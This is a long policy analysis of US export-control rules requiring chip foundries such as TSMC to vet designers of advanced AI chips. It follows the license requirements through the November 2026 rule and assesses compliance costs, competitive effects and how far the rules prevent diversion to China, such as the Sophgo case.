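| 4.C: final destination | The delivery address is a freight forwarder in Dubai | Stop until it knows who will receive the chips |

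The start-up may have a good explanation for the missing engineers, such as a contract with an outside design company. But if that company is in Shenzhen, TSMC has to consider whether the chip's real designer is Chinese. If so, the data sheet would not count.

If the Hong Kong shareholder controls the start-up through other shareholders, it is the ultimate parent, and the start-up was never an authorized designer, which no explanation can change. If the shareholder is a passive investor, TSMC can record this on the form and continue, but it must still take the investor into account in the ownership check required since November.

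Purchase orders from camera manufacturers would help explain the quantity and might also identify the recipients behind the freight forwarder. If the start-up refuses to name them, TSMC must also answer "yes" to question 4.E, on refusals to answer questions about end users. TSMC can then ask BIS for an advisory opinion, apply for a license or turn down the order. If it ships anyway and the chips turn out to be AI processors that needed a license for Dubai, BIS could fine it up to $200 million, and TSMC's own form would be evidence that it knew of the risk.

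## Which shipments need a license

The presumption determines only how a foundry classifies a chip. A foundry that can't overcome it must treat the chip as a data center chip in 3A090.a, and then check whether such chips need a license for that destination and recipient. BIS has changed these license requirements since it issued the rule, and from May 2025 to November 2026 nobody outside the agency could be sure what they were.

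### The worldwide requirement of January 2025

Before 2025, a company needed a license to ship the most powerful AI chips in two main situations. The first was a shipment to Macau or a country in Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. The second, which BIS added in November 2023, was a shipment anywhere to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. An independent company in Singapore could therefore buy the chips without a license.

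BIS closed that gap with the AI Diffusion Rule, published one day before the foundry rule as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a license to ship 3A090.a chips to any destination. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, a legal analysis on Mondaq, explains that BIS did this by moving the ownership-based requirement for these chips from section 744.23 of the EAR to section 742.6. A separate ownership test was no longer needed because every foreign buyer needed a license.

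BIS could therefore write the foundry rule without a separate license requirement. A chip that remained under the presumption needed a license to be shipped to any country, unless an exception applied.

Two license exceptions from the AI Diffusion Rule mattered most to foundries. Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) covered shipments to companies based in 18 close partners, including Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands. Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) covers shipments for developing, producing or storing chips, such as sending wafers to a packager. In the foundry rule, BIS limited both exceptions to chips from approved or authorized designers. TSMC could therefore send Nvidia's AI processors to a packager under ACM, but not a harmless chip from an unlisted Singaporean designer if the presumption still applied.

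BIS expected companies to rely heavily on these exceptions. It forecast 1,704 additional submissions connected with AIA and ACM, more than four times the number of additional license applications.

Other exceptions gave unlisted designers little help. The AI Diffusion Rule also created an exception for low processing performance (LPP). It allowed limited amounts of computing power to go anywhere except arms-embargoed countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The limit was 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 Nvidia H100s. An older exception for powerful chips not meant for data centers was no use either, because a foundry had to presume that the chip was meant for a data center.

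### The February 2025 correction

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made an error in the first row of the license table it printed in January 2025. The row was supposed to apply the worldwide license requirement to 3A090.a, but it listed the entire entry "except 3A090.a". BIS corrected this in February to "RS applies to 3A090.a". RS stands for regional stability, the legal reason for the control.

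In the explanation accompanying the correction, BIS wrote that the January 31 starting date for chips under the presumption was "consistent with the January 16 IFR", meaning the foundry rule. Exporters of other 3A090.a chips did not have to comply with the worldwide requirement until May 15.

BIS connected the worldwide license requirement for presumed chips to the foundry rule and gave it a separate starting date. But the requirement was still in section 742.6, where the AI Diffusion Rule had put it.

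### What BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025

On May 13, 2025, two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It did not explain how this affected foundries. The announcement was not a formal rescission and left the pre-2025 license requirements in place, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The worldwide requirement also remained in the regulations, although BIS had said it would not enforce the rule that created it.

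There was a good argument that foundries still needed licenses worldwide. BIS had suspended enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule, not the foundry rule, and in its February correction it attributed the license requirement for presumed chips to the foundry rule. BIS also continued to treat the foundry rule as active. When it extended the deadline for authorized designers in April 2026, it cited the worldwide provision in section 742.6 when describing the presumption.

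Elizabeth Warren made the opposing argument in her July 2026 letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. On this view, the foundry rule only classified chips and had always depended on the AI Diffusion Rule for the license requirement. If BIS did not enforce that requirement, a foundry could presume that a chip was in 3A090.a and still ship it to Singapore without a license. Warren wrote that the announcement had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the requirement that made it effective.

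BIS strengthened Warren's argument when it tried to clear up a related question. Some exporters had concluded that they could ship AI chips without a license to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, BIS said these shipments still needed a license. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that BIS also confirmed it was not enforcing the requirement in section 742.6 for other recipients. The worldwide requirement for foundries was in the same provision, and nothing in that summary suggests an exception for them.

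On June 17, BIS published a follow-up with a single question and answer, which confirmed that the May guidance also covered equipment containing AI chips but did not mention foundries. According to the Senate Banking Committee letter, the original filename began with "fdd-faqs", presumably for "foundry due diligence", and BIS later changed it. The filename alone doesn't prove that BIS considered guidance for foundries and dropped it, but Warren asked for every draft, which might show whether it did.

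The text of the regulations better supports the view that the requirement survived. An announcement about enforcement can't delete a provision, and BIS had given foundries a separate compliance date. Even so, BIS might not have penalized a foundry for shipping without a license. The foundry could have replied that BIS had publicly promised not to enforce the provision and then ignored repeated requests to clarify it.

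The question still matters for past shipments, because the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty for an export violation. BIS wrote in November 2026 that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", but did not say the same of the foundry rule. The statement would help a foundry defending a shipment from this period.

### The Moolenaar letter and unpackaged dies

Moolenaar, the House committee's chairman, raised the same problem more cautiously than Warren in his August 6, 2026 letter to Kessler. He wrote that the May 2025 announcement had "created ambiguity" over whether foundries could send unpackaged advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks.

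The doubt applied to every chip under the presumption, but most clearly to unpackaged dies, because nobody could attest to their transistor count. If TSMC delivered such dies to an unlisted designer in Singapore, only the license requirement could alert the government to the sale in advance, unless the foundry found a Chinese owner or another reason to stop.

Moolenaar proposed two solutions. BIS could confirm in guidance that the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries, which he said many companies already assumed. Or it could formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and add a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and OSATs to section 744.23. Either would have ended the worldwide requirement's dependence on a rule that BIS did not enforce.

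Moolenaar also wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had continued to follow the foundry rule. If so, the ambiguity may have had little effect on shipments. But the letter gives no other evidence of their compliance, and he asked BIS whether it had found any diversion resulting from foundries ignoring the rule.

In the letter, Warren requested a staff briefing by August 31. BIS appears to have published no reply, and the Commerce Department did not respond to Alper's request for comment. According to the letter, Kessler had testified in July that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls. That was true on either reading, since shipments to Chinese-owned companies needed a license anyway. His testimony did not settle whether a foundry needed a license when it did not know that its customer was a front.

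In June, two senators, one from each party, urged the administration to stop contract chipmakers from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, as Reuters reported in *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

### The November 2026 rule

BIS resolved the uncertainty for new shipments on November 19, 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (91 FR 74970) took effect. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and removes the worldwide license requirement. This was half of Moolenaar's second proposal. BIS did not adopt the other half, a separate worldwide requirement for foundries, and relied on a list of destinations instead.

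The rule restores the earlier requirements for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

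The license requirement is also harder to avoid, because designers based or ultimately headquartered in these places can no longer rely on a transistor count. A chip from a Singaporean start-up now stays in 3A090.a whether it is small or large.

The table shows when a presumed chip needs a license because of its destination or the recipient's ownership. Other controls, such as the Entity List, can still require one.

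| Destination | Recipient | License |
|---|---|---|
| Group D:5 or Macau | Any company | Required |
| Any other foreign country | Company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau | Required |
| Group D:1 or D:4 | Any other company | Required, with a possible exemption for Israel |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States | Not required if the shipper meets the reporting conditions |
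| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Any other company | Required |
| Elsewhere, including Taiwan and most close partners | Any other company | Not required |

The last row greatly changes the presumption's effect. If the Dutch start-up with the driver assistance chip loses its authorized status, TSMC can still ship the chip to the Netherlands without a license, but it needs one to send the wafers to a packager in Malaysia, unless an exception applies.

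A foundry can also send bare dies without a BIS license to an unlisted designer in the Philippines or Chile, provided the designer has no parent in a D:5 country or Macau. This is true even though the presumption applies. Moolenaar's preferred requirement would have covered such a shipment. He still welcomed the new rule in the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), in a statement that did not mention foundries.

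Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two license exceptions from the AI Diffusion Rule that matter to chipmakers, ACM and AIA. ACM is still useful for moving AI chips between factories in countries that face a license requirement. If BIS has kept the condition about designers, ACM won't help with a presumed chip from an unlisted company. AIA no longer serves a purpose, because shipments to companies based in the partner countries it covered no longer need a license.

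The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips applies worldwide. US law therefore still covers a chip that a foundry ships without a license if the buyer later wants to send it to Malaysia or transfer it to a Chinese-owned company.

The rule mainly concerns remote access. It requires a license for AI chips if the shipper knows they will go to data centers that supply more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s' worth, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 countries or Macau, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

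### Partner countries and US-owned companies

Israel is the hardest country in the table to classify. Before 2025 it was exempt because the license requirement did not cover countries in the D groups that were also in Group A:5 or A:6. Morrison Foerster says the new rule restores the prior requirements, which suggests that the exemption has returned, but a foundry should confirm this in section 742.6 before shipping a presumed chip to Israel without a license.

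Membership of A:6 can't be a general exemption from the new rule, because Singapore is also in A:6. If the exemption covered the five added countries, BIS would have imposed a license requirement on Singapore and then removed it. The A:5 exemption matters less in practice, because the close partners in A:5 are rarely also in a D group.

The exemption for US-owned companies is clearer but applies only in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, not in the D groups. A Singaporean subsidiary of an American company can therefore receive chips presumed to be restricted without a license if the shipper makes the required reports, but one owned by a Dutch or Japanese company can't, even though its parent could receive the same chips at home.

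It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a foundry sends wafers to an American-owned packager in Malaysia for a designer elsewhere. According to Morrison Foerster, the exemption depends on a qualifying "ultimate consignee" or end user. The packager receives the wafers but doesn't own them or use the finished chips. A foundry would be safer treating the exemption as unavailable until BIS explains how it applies to packaging.

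### One Singapore order on four dates

Suppose an unlisted designer in Singapore orders 100,000 video processors from TSMC. Its Singaporean founders own the company, so it has no Chinese or American parent. The chip has a TPP of 900, which is too low for 3A090.a, and its package has a transistor count of 24 billion and no HBM. The designer wants delivery in Singapore, either as finished chips packaged by ASE, an approved OSAT in Taiwan, or as bare dies.

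| Date | Finished chips from ASE | Bare dies from TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | No license | No license |
| March 2025 | No license | License required |
| Summer 2025 | No license | Unclear |
| After November 19, 2026 | License required | License required |

In late 2024 there was no presumption, and the order did not meet the criteria of Red Flag 19. TSMC could rely on the designer's performance figures. Even if those figures had been false and the product had been an AI processor, a sale to an independent Singaporean company would not have needed a license.

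By March 2025, TSMC had to presume that the chips were controlled under ECCN 3A090.a. ASE could overcome that presumption by attesting that each chip had 24 billion transistors. Nobody could make that attestation for bare dies, so the worldwide license requirement applied to them. License Exceptions AIA and ACM were unavailable because the designer was neither approved nor authorized. License Exception LPP would not have covered the order either, because 100,000 chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 900 each come to 90 million TPP, over three times the annual limit.

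In summer 2025, the finished chips still needed no license because of ASE's attestation, whatever BIS had done to the worldwide requirement. Whether TSMC needed a license for the bare dies was disputed. The February correction required one, but TSMC could ship without it if the enforcement pause also covered foundries. A cautious foundry would have applied for a license or asked BIS for written advice.

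TSMC can send the wafers to ASE without a license because both companies are in Taiwan and the designer has no parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Because the designer is in Singapore, ASE has not been able to clear the finished chips with a transistor count since November 19, 2026, so it needs a license to send them there. If the designer takes bare dies instead, TSMC needs the license.

It is unclear whether ASE needs a license to deliver the chips to a customer in Germany. Based only on the list of destinations, it does not, even though the chips' designer is in Singapore. But BIS says the reduced options give it oversight of companies that are headquartered in certain countries and use production capacity elsewhere. It would not get that oversight if none of the chips entered a listed country. Until BIS clarifies this, the foundry should check the amended provisions on designers as well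 as the destination.

According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule has a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way. Advanced wafers take months to make, so the grace period presumably doesn't help an order that was still in the factory on November 19.

### How BIS reviews applications

When reviewing a license application, BIS can consider the chip's actual design, test results and intended customers, while Note 1 restricts the evidence a foundry may use to overcome the presumption. The Singaporean designer could therefore show BIS that its video processor is not an AI chip, even though TSMC can't act on the same evidence alone.

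BIS treats applications differently depending on where the chips will go:

- **China and Macau.** The starting point for 3A090.a chips was a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS expected to refuse unless the applicant gave it a strong reason not to. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS changed this to case-by-case review for certain chips. They must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.
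- **Other D:5 countries, and companies based or owned in D:5 or Macau but located elsewhere.** The January 2026 change concerned shipments to China and Macau, so these applicants should still expect a presumption of denial.
- **Groups D:1 and D:4.** Before 2025, BIS reviewed applications for these countries more favorably than those for D:5, provided that the recipient had no parent in D:5 or Macau. Its summary of the November rule does not say whether it has restored that policy.
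- **The five added countries.** The summary gives no review policy for them either. Since BIS added them because of diversion, an applicant should expect questions about who will receive the chips and whether they could be resold.

The conditions for case-by-case review in the Federal Register (2026) suit American AI chips much better than ordinary Chinese phone processors, even though those processors are far below both performance limits. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. If a Chinese company sells its phone processor only in China, the permitted amount is therefore zero.

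The applicant must also show that making chips for China won't take foundry capacity from US users' chips at a similar or more advanced node, which is difficult when advanced factories are full. It is also unclear whether the policy covers foundries, because BIS describes it as a policy for exports, and a shipment from Taiwan to China is normally a reexport under the EAR. A Chinese designer that can no longer rely on the transistor count to avoid needing a license therefore has little reason to expect one.

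For other applicants, the delay may matter more than the risk of refusal. Under the EAR, the agencies have 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but some waiting time does not count, including time spent on questions to the applicant. A license can cover repeated shipments and normally lasts four years, so a designer with a stable product may have to apply only once.

BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027. The rule applies in the meantime, so a foundry that asks BIS to clarify how it treats Israel, American-owned packagers or deliveries to third countries must decide how to handle those orders before BIS answers.

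## Compliance costs and competitive effects

### The government's estimates

BIS expected the rule to take companies very little time. Its paperwork estimate put the 1,704 additional submissions a year at 385 hours, or less than 14 minutes each. BIS also uses a standard figure of 29.4 minutes per license application, so the 375 additional applications would add about 184 hours. At $100 an hour, the combined 569 hours would cost roughly $57,000 a year for all foundries, packagers and designers worldwide.

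The estimate of 1,704 submissions is more plausible than the estimated time per submission. TSMC alone made almost 12,000 products for 522 customers in 2024, although many came from older processes that the rule doesn't cover. If every submission were a foundry's quarterly report on one designer, 1,704 would cover 426 designers for a year. That may be about right for authorized designers, but the total would then exclude the documents that companies send each other, and BIS says it counted some of those.

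A foundry can't answer the 21 questions about a new customer in 14 minutes if it has to read corporate filings and check managers against lists of restricted companies. It might manage this for a familiar customer whose answers haven't changed since the last quarter. The 29.4 minutes for a license application can only cover filling out the form, not collecting the technical evidence or waiting for an answer.

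BIS's estimates for the April 2026 extension are no more convincing. BIS allowed 38 hours for 75 additional advisory opinion requests, about half an hour each, although an applicant for approved status has to describe its owners, its sites and the chips it plans to design. It allowed 385 hours for 20 additional approved designers, or about 19 hours each. BIS had given the same 385-hour total 15 months earlier for 1,704 submissions, which suggests that it copied the number.

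These paperwork estimates, which the law requires, leave out most of what a rule can cost. The government did not classify either rule as a "significant regulatory action", which would have called for a fuller assessment of costs and benefits. BIS also prepared no analysis of the effect on small businesses, because export rules are exempt from the procedure that triggers such an analysis. There is therefore no official estimate of delayed products, lost orders or chips that designers shrank to stay below the transistor limit.

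Those costs probably matter much more than the cost of the paperwork. Even if BIS underestimated the paperwork a hundredfold, it would cost less than $6 million a year, compared with TSMC's 2024 revenue of about $90 billion. BIS called the burden "minimal" because a small number of foundries report for a much larger number of designers. That is a fair defense of the quarterly report, but it doesn't address designers whose chips nobody can vouch for.

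### What the chip industry asked BIS to change

BIS had received 15 comments on the rule by March 15, 2025. One came from the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US chip industry's revenue and include many foreign companies. The association asked BIS to make seven changes to the foundry provisions and publish answers to technical questions, but it did not ask BIS to withdraw the rule.

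BIS appears to have made none of the seven requested changes. Its February 2025 correction came before the comments, and the April 2026 rule changed only the dates for authorized designers. BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule mentions none of the requests, and that rule made the presumption harder to overcome.

The association wanted BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for training AI. This would have helped unlisted designers most, because they could have used any packager for a small chip. But a chip with just under 10 billion transistors and the H100's ratio of performance to transistors would have a TPP of about 1,980 and a performance density far above 5.92, so it would be in 3A090.a. A customer could also combine several of these dies in one package. The association anticipated part of this objection and offered to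 limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent, such as a direct connection between dies.

Foundries let several customers share the cost of a wafer by combining their designs on it. These "multi-project wafers" typically give each customer a few hundred prototype dies to test, often delivered unpackaged. Because nobody can attest to the transistor count of unpackaged dies, an unlisted designer can be unable to obtain prototypes before it has a product to sell. The association asked BIS to exempt these wafers completely. As a fallback, it proposed that BIS accept the foundry's own transistor count, or exempt up to 600 unpackaged dies or 10 wafers per customer on each shared run.

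The association's request for a prototype exemption is its most persuasive because the quantity is so small. Huawei reportedly obtained 2.9 million dies through Sophgo, and 600 dies is about 0.02 percent of that. BIS could have added an annual limit to stop a customer from ordering one run after another. The association's technical argument for the exemption is weaker. It wrote that a die's transistor count is fixed once the foundry has cut the wafer, which minimizes the risk of somebody packaging it into a more powerful chip, but a packager can still combine several finished dies.

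Foundries make test chips to check their own processes and sometimes send them to an OSAT for packaging and return. The association proposed a sentence excluding these chips from the presumption, which seems unobjectionable because no customer ever receives them. BIS may already have excluded them, since it described foundries in the preamble as manufacturers of other companies' designs, but the note itself contains no such exclusion.

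Designers fill empty areas of a chip with dummy transistors, which do nothing in the circuit, so that etching and polishing affect the whole surface evenly. The association asked BIS to exclude them from the transistor count. The change would affect only layout counts, where BIS's instruction to include "active and passive" transistors arguably covers the dummies. Excluding them would make the count a better indication of computing power, but the foundry would need a reliable way to identify them.

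The association objected that an OSAT can't give an accurate attestation about a package it hasn't built yet. It asked BIS to let foundries ship wafers to approved OSATs without an attestation. The main check would remain, because the OSAT would still have to overcome the presumption before shipping the finished chips. BIS would lose the earlier check, which can stop an unsuitable order before any dies leave the foundry. That loss seems acceptable if BIS trusts the OSATs it has approved, but less so if a customer can ask for its dies back unpackaged.

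BIS did not say whether an approved company's subsidiaries are approved too. The association wanted BIS to confirm that they are, wherever they are located, or at least to let the parent attest for a packaging plant in a D:5 country. Otherwise, it warned, foreign packagers would take work from American companies' plants without any gain in security. Amkor's plant in Shanghai could lose work this way. But Chinese packagers can't be approved, so they couldn't take over work that depends on a transistor count. That work would go to companies such as ASE, or to Amkor's plants in other countries.

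Last, the association asked BIS to reserve the OSAT list for companies that package or assemble chips, because a company that only tests chips can't confirm what is in the package. This would remove an ambiguity in the rule and do little harm, since test companies have little use for approval.

The association also complained that US chip controls in general cause foreign customers to replace American technology with products outside US jurisdiction, and it asked the government to examine whether past restrictions had achieved their goals. It gave no figures for sales lost because of the foundry rule, which had then applied for only six weeks.

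### Who bears the work

Lin and Harithas concluded in a CSIS analysis that the rule places the heaviest compliance burden on foundries. A foundry has to collect information about its customers, report it to BIS and check what designers and packagers tell it about a chip. They also found that the rule reaches further than the industry had expected, because a chip with no AI use can be held up if no party the rule accepts will vouch for it. Lin was a lawyer at TSMC for years, so she is well informed about the subject but not neutral.

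BIS requires the know-your-customer form only for authorized designers, so describing it as a requirement for all of a foundry's design customers overstates that part of the burden. Foundries don't have to complete it for Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Broadcom or MediaTek, which are among TSMC's largest customers.

They mostly advise companies to get the right status quickly. Eligible designers should work with their foundries to become authorized and then apply for approval, and packagers should apply for approval if they want to keep working on advanced chips. They doubt that BIS has the capacity to enforce both the rule and the AI Diffusion Rule, and suggest more staff, money and technology. But they regard export controls as "speed bumps" that give the United States limited time. In their view, Washington should prioritize keeping its technological lead over having the strictest possible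 controls, and should avoid weakening the whole group by imposing costs on allied companies.

BIS defends the rule by saying that foundries had asked for clearer instructions and that most of their business can continue as before. Its claim that customers in qualifying places provide the "vast majority" of foundry revenue is credible. TSMC received about 70 percent of its 2024 revenue from customers headquartered in North America and about 11 percent from customers in China. The rule affected only part of that 11 percent, which includes chips from older processes that the rule doesn't cover.

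A valid attestation gives foundries certainty, though the value of that certainty is hard to quantify. It matters a lot to a company like TSMC, which faces a possible $1 billion penalty for earlier shipments. But the certainty was incomplete until November 2026, because foundries could not be sure which destinations required a license for chips covered by the presumption.

### TSMC, Samsung and Intel

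The rule does little to change competition among the three leading foundries, because a designer can't avoid it by switching between them. All three are also approved OSATs, so they can offer customers the same attestations of transistor count.

How much the rule costs a foundry depends on its customers. TSMC has the most customers to check, but the largest are on the approved list, and it can spread the cost of a compliance department over much more revenue. A foundry trying to win business from small foreign designers has to do more checking for each dollar it earns. Samsung and Intel are looking for new customers, so the rule probably affects them more than TSMC. No published figures show that either has lost an order because of the rule.

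SMIC is the one important competitor in a different position, because it can offer Chinese designers a way to make chips without depending on a foreign foundry's attestations. But SMIC's advanced capacity is scarce, and Huawei uses much of it. A Chinese phone company that moves from TSMC to SMIC would compete for the same production lines that make Huawei's AI processors, an outcome the US government might not object to.

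### Established designers and start-ups

A foundry has fewer checks to make for an approved designer than for an unlisted one with the same order, and it has no quarterly report to file. The reduced work and lower legal risk give foundries a reason to prefer approved designers when production capacity is short, although there is no evidence so far that foundries have turned anyone away on this basis.

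Compliance has cost start-ups in Taiwan and the partner countries little because they have automatic authorized status. Their disadvantage will grow after December 31, 2026, when they also have to apply for approval. A large company can assign lawyers to the application and keep selling older products, while a start-up with one chip may have nothing else to sell. Investors may also hesitate to fund a start-up whose right to vouch for its chip could expire.

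A start-up that loses its approved status might hire an approved company such as Broadcom or Marvell to design its chip. If the approved company's attestation counts, the rule has made that attestation a valuable service that these companies can sell to smaller competitors.

Small designers in Singapore, Malaysia and the other countries that BIS added in November are in a worse position, because only approval can now help them. BIS justifies treating them differently by citing the risk of diversion in these countries. But the change affects honest designers as much as front companies, and BIS has not offered honest designers temporary status while they wait for a decision.

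### Chinese designers of ordinary chips

The rule burdens Chinese designers the most, even when their chips are not for data centers. Before 2025, an unlisted Chinese company could have TSMC make a phone or car processor based on the company's own performance figures. Since November 2026, such a company has had no way to overcome the rule's presumption that its chip is designed for data centers.

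The most concrete early effect was on packaging. Lin and Harithas cite reports that TSMC halted shipments to packaging plants in China. These reports indicate that the rule changed TSMC's behavior within weeks, but there appears to be no public figure for the number of orders held back, moved or canceled. Changing packagers takes time because the new company usually has to adapt the package and test its reliability.

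The restrictions now cover some chips that fall below every TPP threshold in 3A090.a. One is the Journey 5, a driver-assistance chip that Horizon Robotics of Beijing designed and TSMC makes on a 16 nanometer process. It performs 128 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 128 × 8 = 1,024. A single conventional die from that process also can't reach 30 billion transistors, so until November 2026 an approved OSAT could clear the chip. Now TSMC has to treat it as a data center chip and needs a license to ship it to Horizon.

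Designers outside China that sell competing chips may benefit. Qualcomm and MediaTek sell phone processors to Chinese phone companies, and Nvidia and Qualcomm sell driver-assistance chips to Chinese carmakers. All three are approved designers and can attest that their ordinary chips are outside 3A090.a. Xiaomi may therefore find it easier to buy a processor from Qualcomm than to have TSMC make its own. This is a prediction, because the November rule is only weeks old, and Chinese companies or their government may prefer a slower domestic chip to greater dependence on American suppliers.

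BIS can defend this burden by pointing to Sophgo. A front company pretending to order car chips can give a foundry the same paperwork as a Chinese company that is really ordering them, and BIS decided not to make the foundry tell them apart. The Korean journalist 이 describes a related concern behind the November change, that Chinese investors could set up companies in Southeast Asia and split AI chips into designs just below the transistor limit. The calculations for small dies show that this was technically possible. The burden therefore falls on ordinary designers partly because transistor count is a poor measure of AI performance.

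Chinese packagers are expanding. Li (2026), in *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs*, reports that the effort extends beyond the largest companies to specialists and start-ups, many of them aiming at AI and high-performance computing. Li connects the expansion to restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which make it harder for China to move to more advanced nodes and increase the value of combining dies in one package. The foundry rule excludes all of these companies from its approved list, but China would probably be investing in packaging even without the rule.

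### Approved packagers and the November 2026 change

For almost 22 months, approval gave the 24 listed OSATs an advantage over other packagers in competing for designers that could not attest to performance. TSMC, Samsung and Intel benefited twice because they could offer both manufacturing and an acceptable attestation.

The November change removed many of the customers that made approval valuable. It also put KESM in Malaysia, Fabrinet in Thailand and HT Micron in Brazil at a disadvantage, because these three approved OSATs are based in countries that BIS added to the license requirement. A foundry generally needs a license or an exception to send them wafers that are still under the presumption, but not to send the same wafers to most packagers in Taiwan or South Korea.

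South Korea has six of the 24 approved OSATs, and 이 reported concern that both Samsung's foundry and the packagers would suffer. Korean companies had used the transistor count as a "fast track" for chips from designers in third countries. The concern is more convincing for Samsung's foundry than for the packagers, since two of the packagers, Steco and Doosan Tesna, probably do little work that depends on a transistor count. South Korean designers can attest to their own chips' performance for now, so the packagers' domestic business should continue. The packagers could lose only work from foreign designers that BIS has cut off, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much work that is.

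Morrison Foerster wrote that companies had not generally anticipated some of the rule's revisions, which would have "major implications for a broad set of industries". The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave foundries little warning because it describes a measure about remote access to data centers and does not mention the presumption. It also states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which may help explain why the new text doesn't take up the comments that companies sent to BIS in 2025.

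Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to evade other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with US authorities (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Okun and Viterale (2026), two consultants at APAC Advisors, argue in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that companies in Singapore and Malaysia will find it harder to remain part of both the American and the Chinese technology industries. Both responses concern the whole November rule, whose license requirement for AI chips affects many more companies than its change for chip designers.

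Malaysia illustrates how uncertain the effect on designers is. In October, Tan (2026), in *Malaysian chip designers eye new business through Japanese foundry Rapidus*, reported that Malaysian companies had joined the design network of Rapidus, which is developing a 2 nanometer process. Singapore's Quest Global also joined. Six weeks later, BIS stopped letting such companies use the transistor count to clear their own chips. They can still do design work for Japanese customers, but only if the foundry can treat the customer as the designer.

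At least one Malaysian chip designer expects no significant harm, according to the headline of Design & Reuse's *SkyeChip sees no material impact from new US chip export restrictions*. This is only the company's forecast about its own business, and SkyeChip may be less exposed than others because it also licenses circuit designs for use in other companies' chips. A designer that orders its own advanced chips from a foundry and sells them from Malaysia would have more reason to worry.

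## How far the rule prevents diversion

The rule would have stopped the Sophgo order. There is little public evidence on whether it has stopped any others, and some evidence that Chinese AI chip designers kept using foreign foundries for almost two years after it took effect.

### The Sophgo order under the rule

If the rule had been in force when Sophgo placed its order, before Sophgo was added to the Entity List, TSMC would have needed to know the node, where Sophgo was headquartered and who would package the dies. TSMC knew the node because it ran the 7 nanometer process itself, Sophgo's headquarters in Xiamen was public, and TSMC could have asked about the packaging.

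Under the rule, TSMC could not have relied on Sophgo's data sheet, because Sophgo is headquartered in China, or on a transistor count, because no approved packager was involved. TSMC would have had to treat the chips as 3A090.a and apply for a license to ship them to China, which BIS would probably have refused. TSMC would have needed the license even if it did not know how fast the chip was or that Huawei wanted it.

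The Sophgo case is an easy test of the rule because Sophgo was openly Chinese and took bare dies. The table shows how the rule treats other ways of placing the order, assuming the buyer is not on the Entity List.

| Version of the order | Spring 2025 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese designer, bare dies | License required | License required |
| Chinese designer, same die, packaged by an approved OSAT | License required on a density count; a layout count might have cleared it | License required |
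| Chinese designer, AI die of 270 mm², packaged by an approved OSAT | No license if the foundry doesn't know the true performance | License required |
| Front company in Singapore, bare dies | License required | License required |
| Front company in Ireland with a false data sheet | No license if the foundry believes the data sheet | License required if the front has a Chinese parent, which the foundry has to discover |

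To use the 270 square millimeter die, Huawei's engineers would have had to redesign the processor, and each package would have delivered less computing power. The Irish front company is the more serious problem. Even real AI chips can now go to most close partners without a license, so the presumption adds little protection in such a case, and preventing diversion depends on whether the foundry finds out who is behind its customer.

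### The enforcement record

The US investigation of TSMC has produced no public penalty. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more. In December 2025, the House Select Committee on China praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable" for nearly three million chips in a press release, *Chinese Chip Production Lags Far Behind U.S. Thanks To American Export Controls* (2025). But Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, still referred to a "potential" penalty in his August 2026 letter to BIS, and there appears to have been no settlement, charge or fine since.

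BIS still has time to impose a penalty, because the dies went to Sophgo in 2023 and 2024 and the usual five-year limit only starts to run out in 2028. But the penalty would be for shipments made under the older rules, so it would not be evidence of how well foundries follow the new one.

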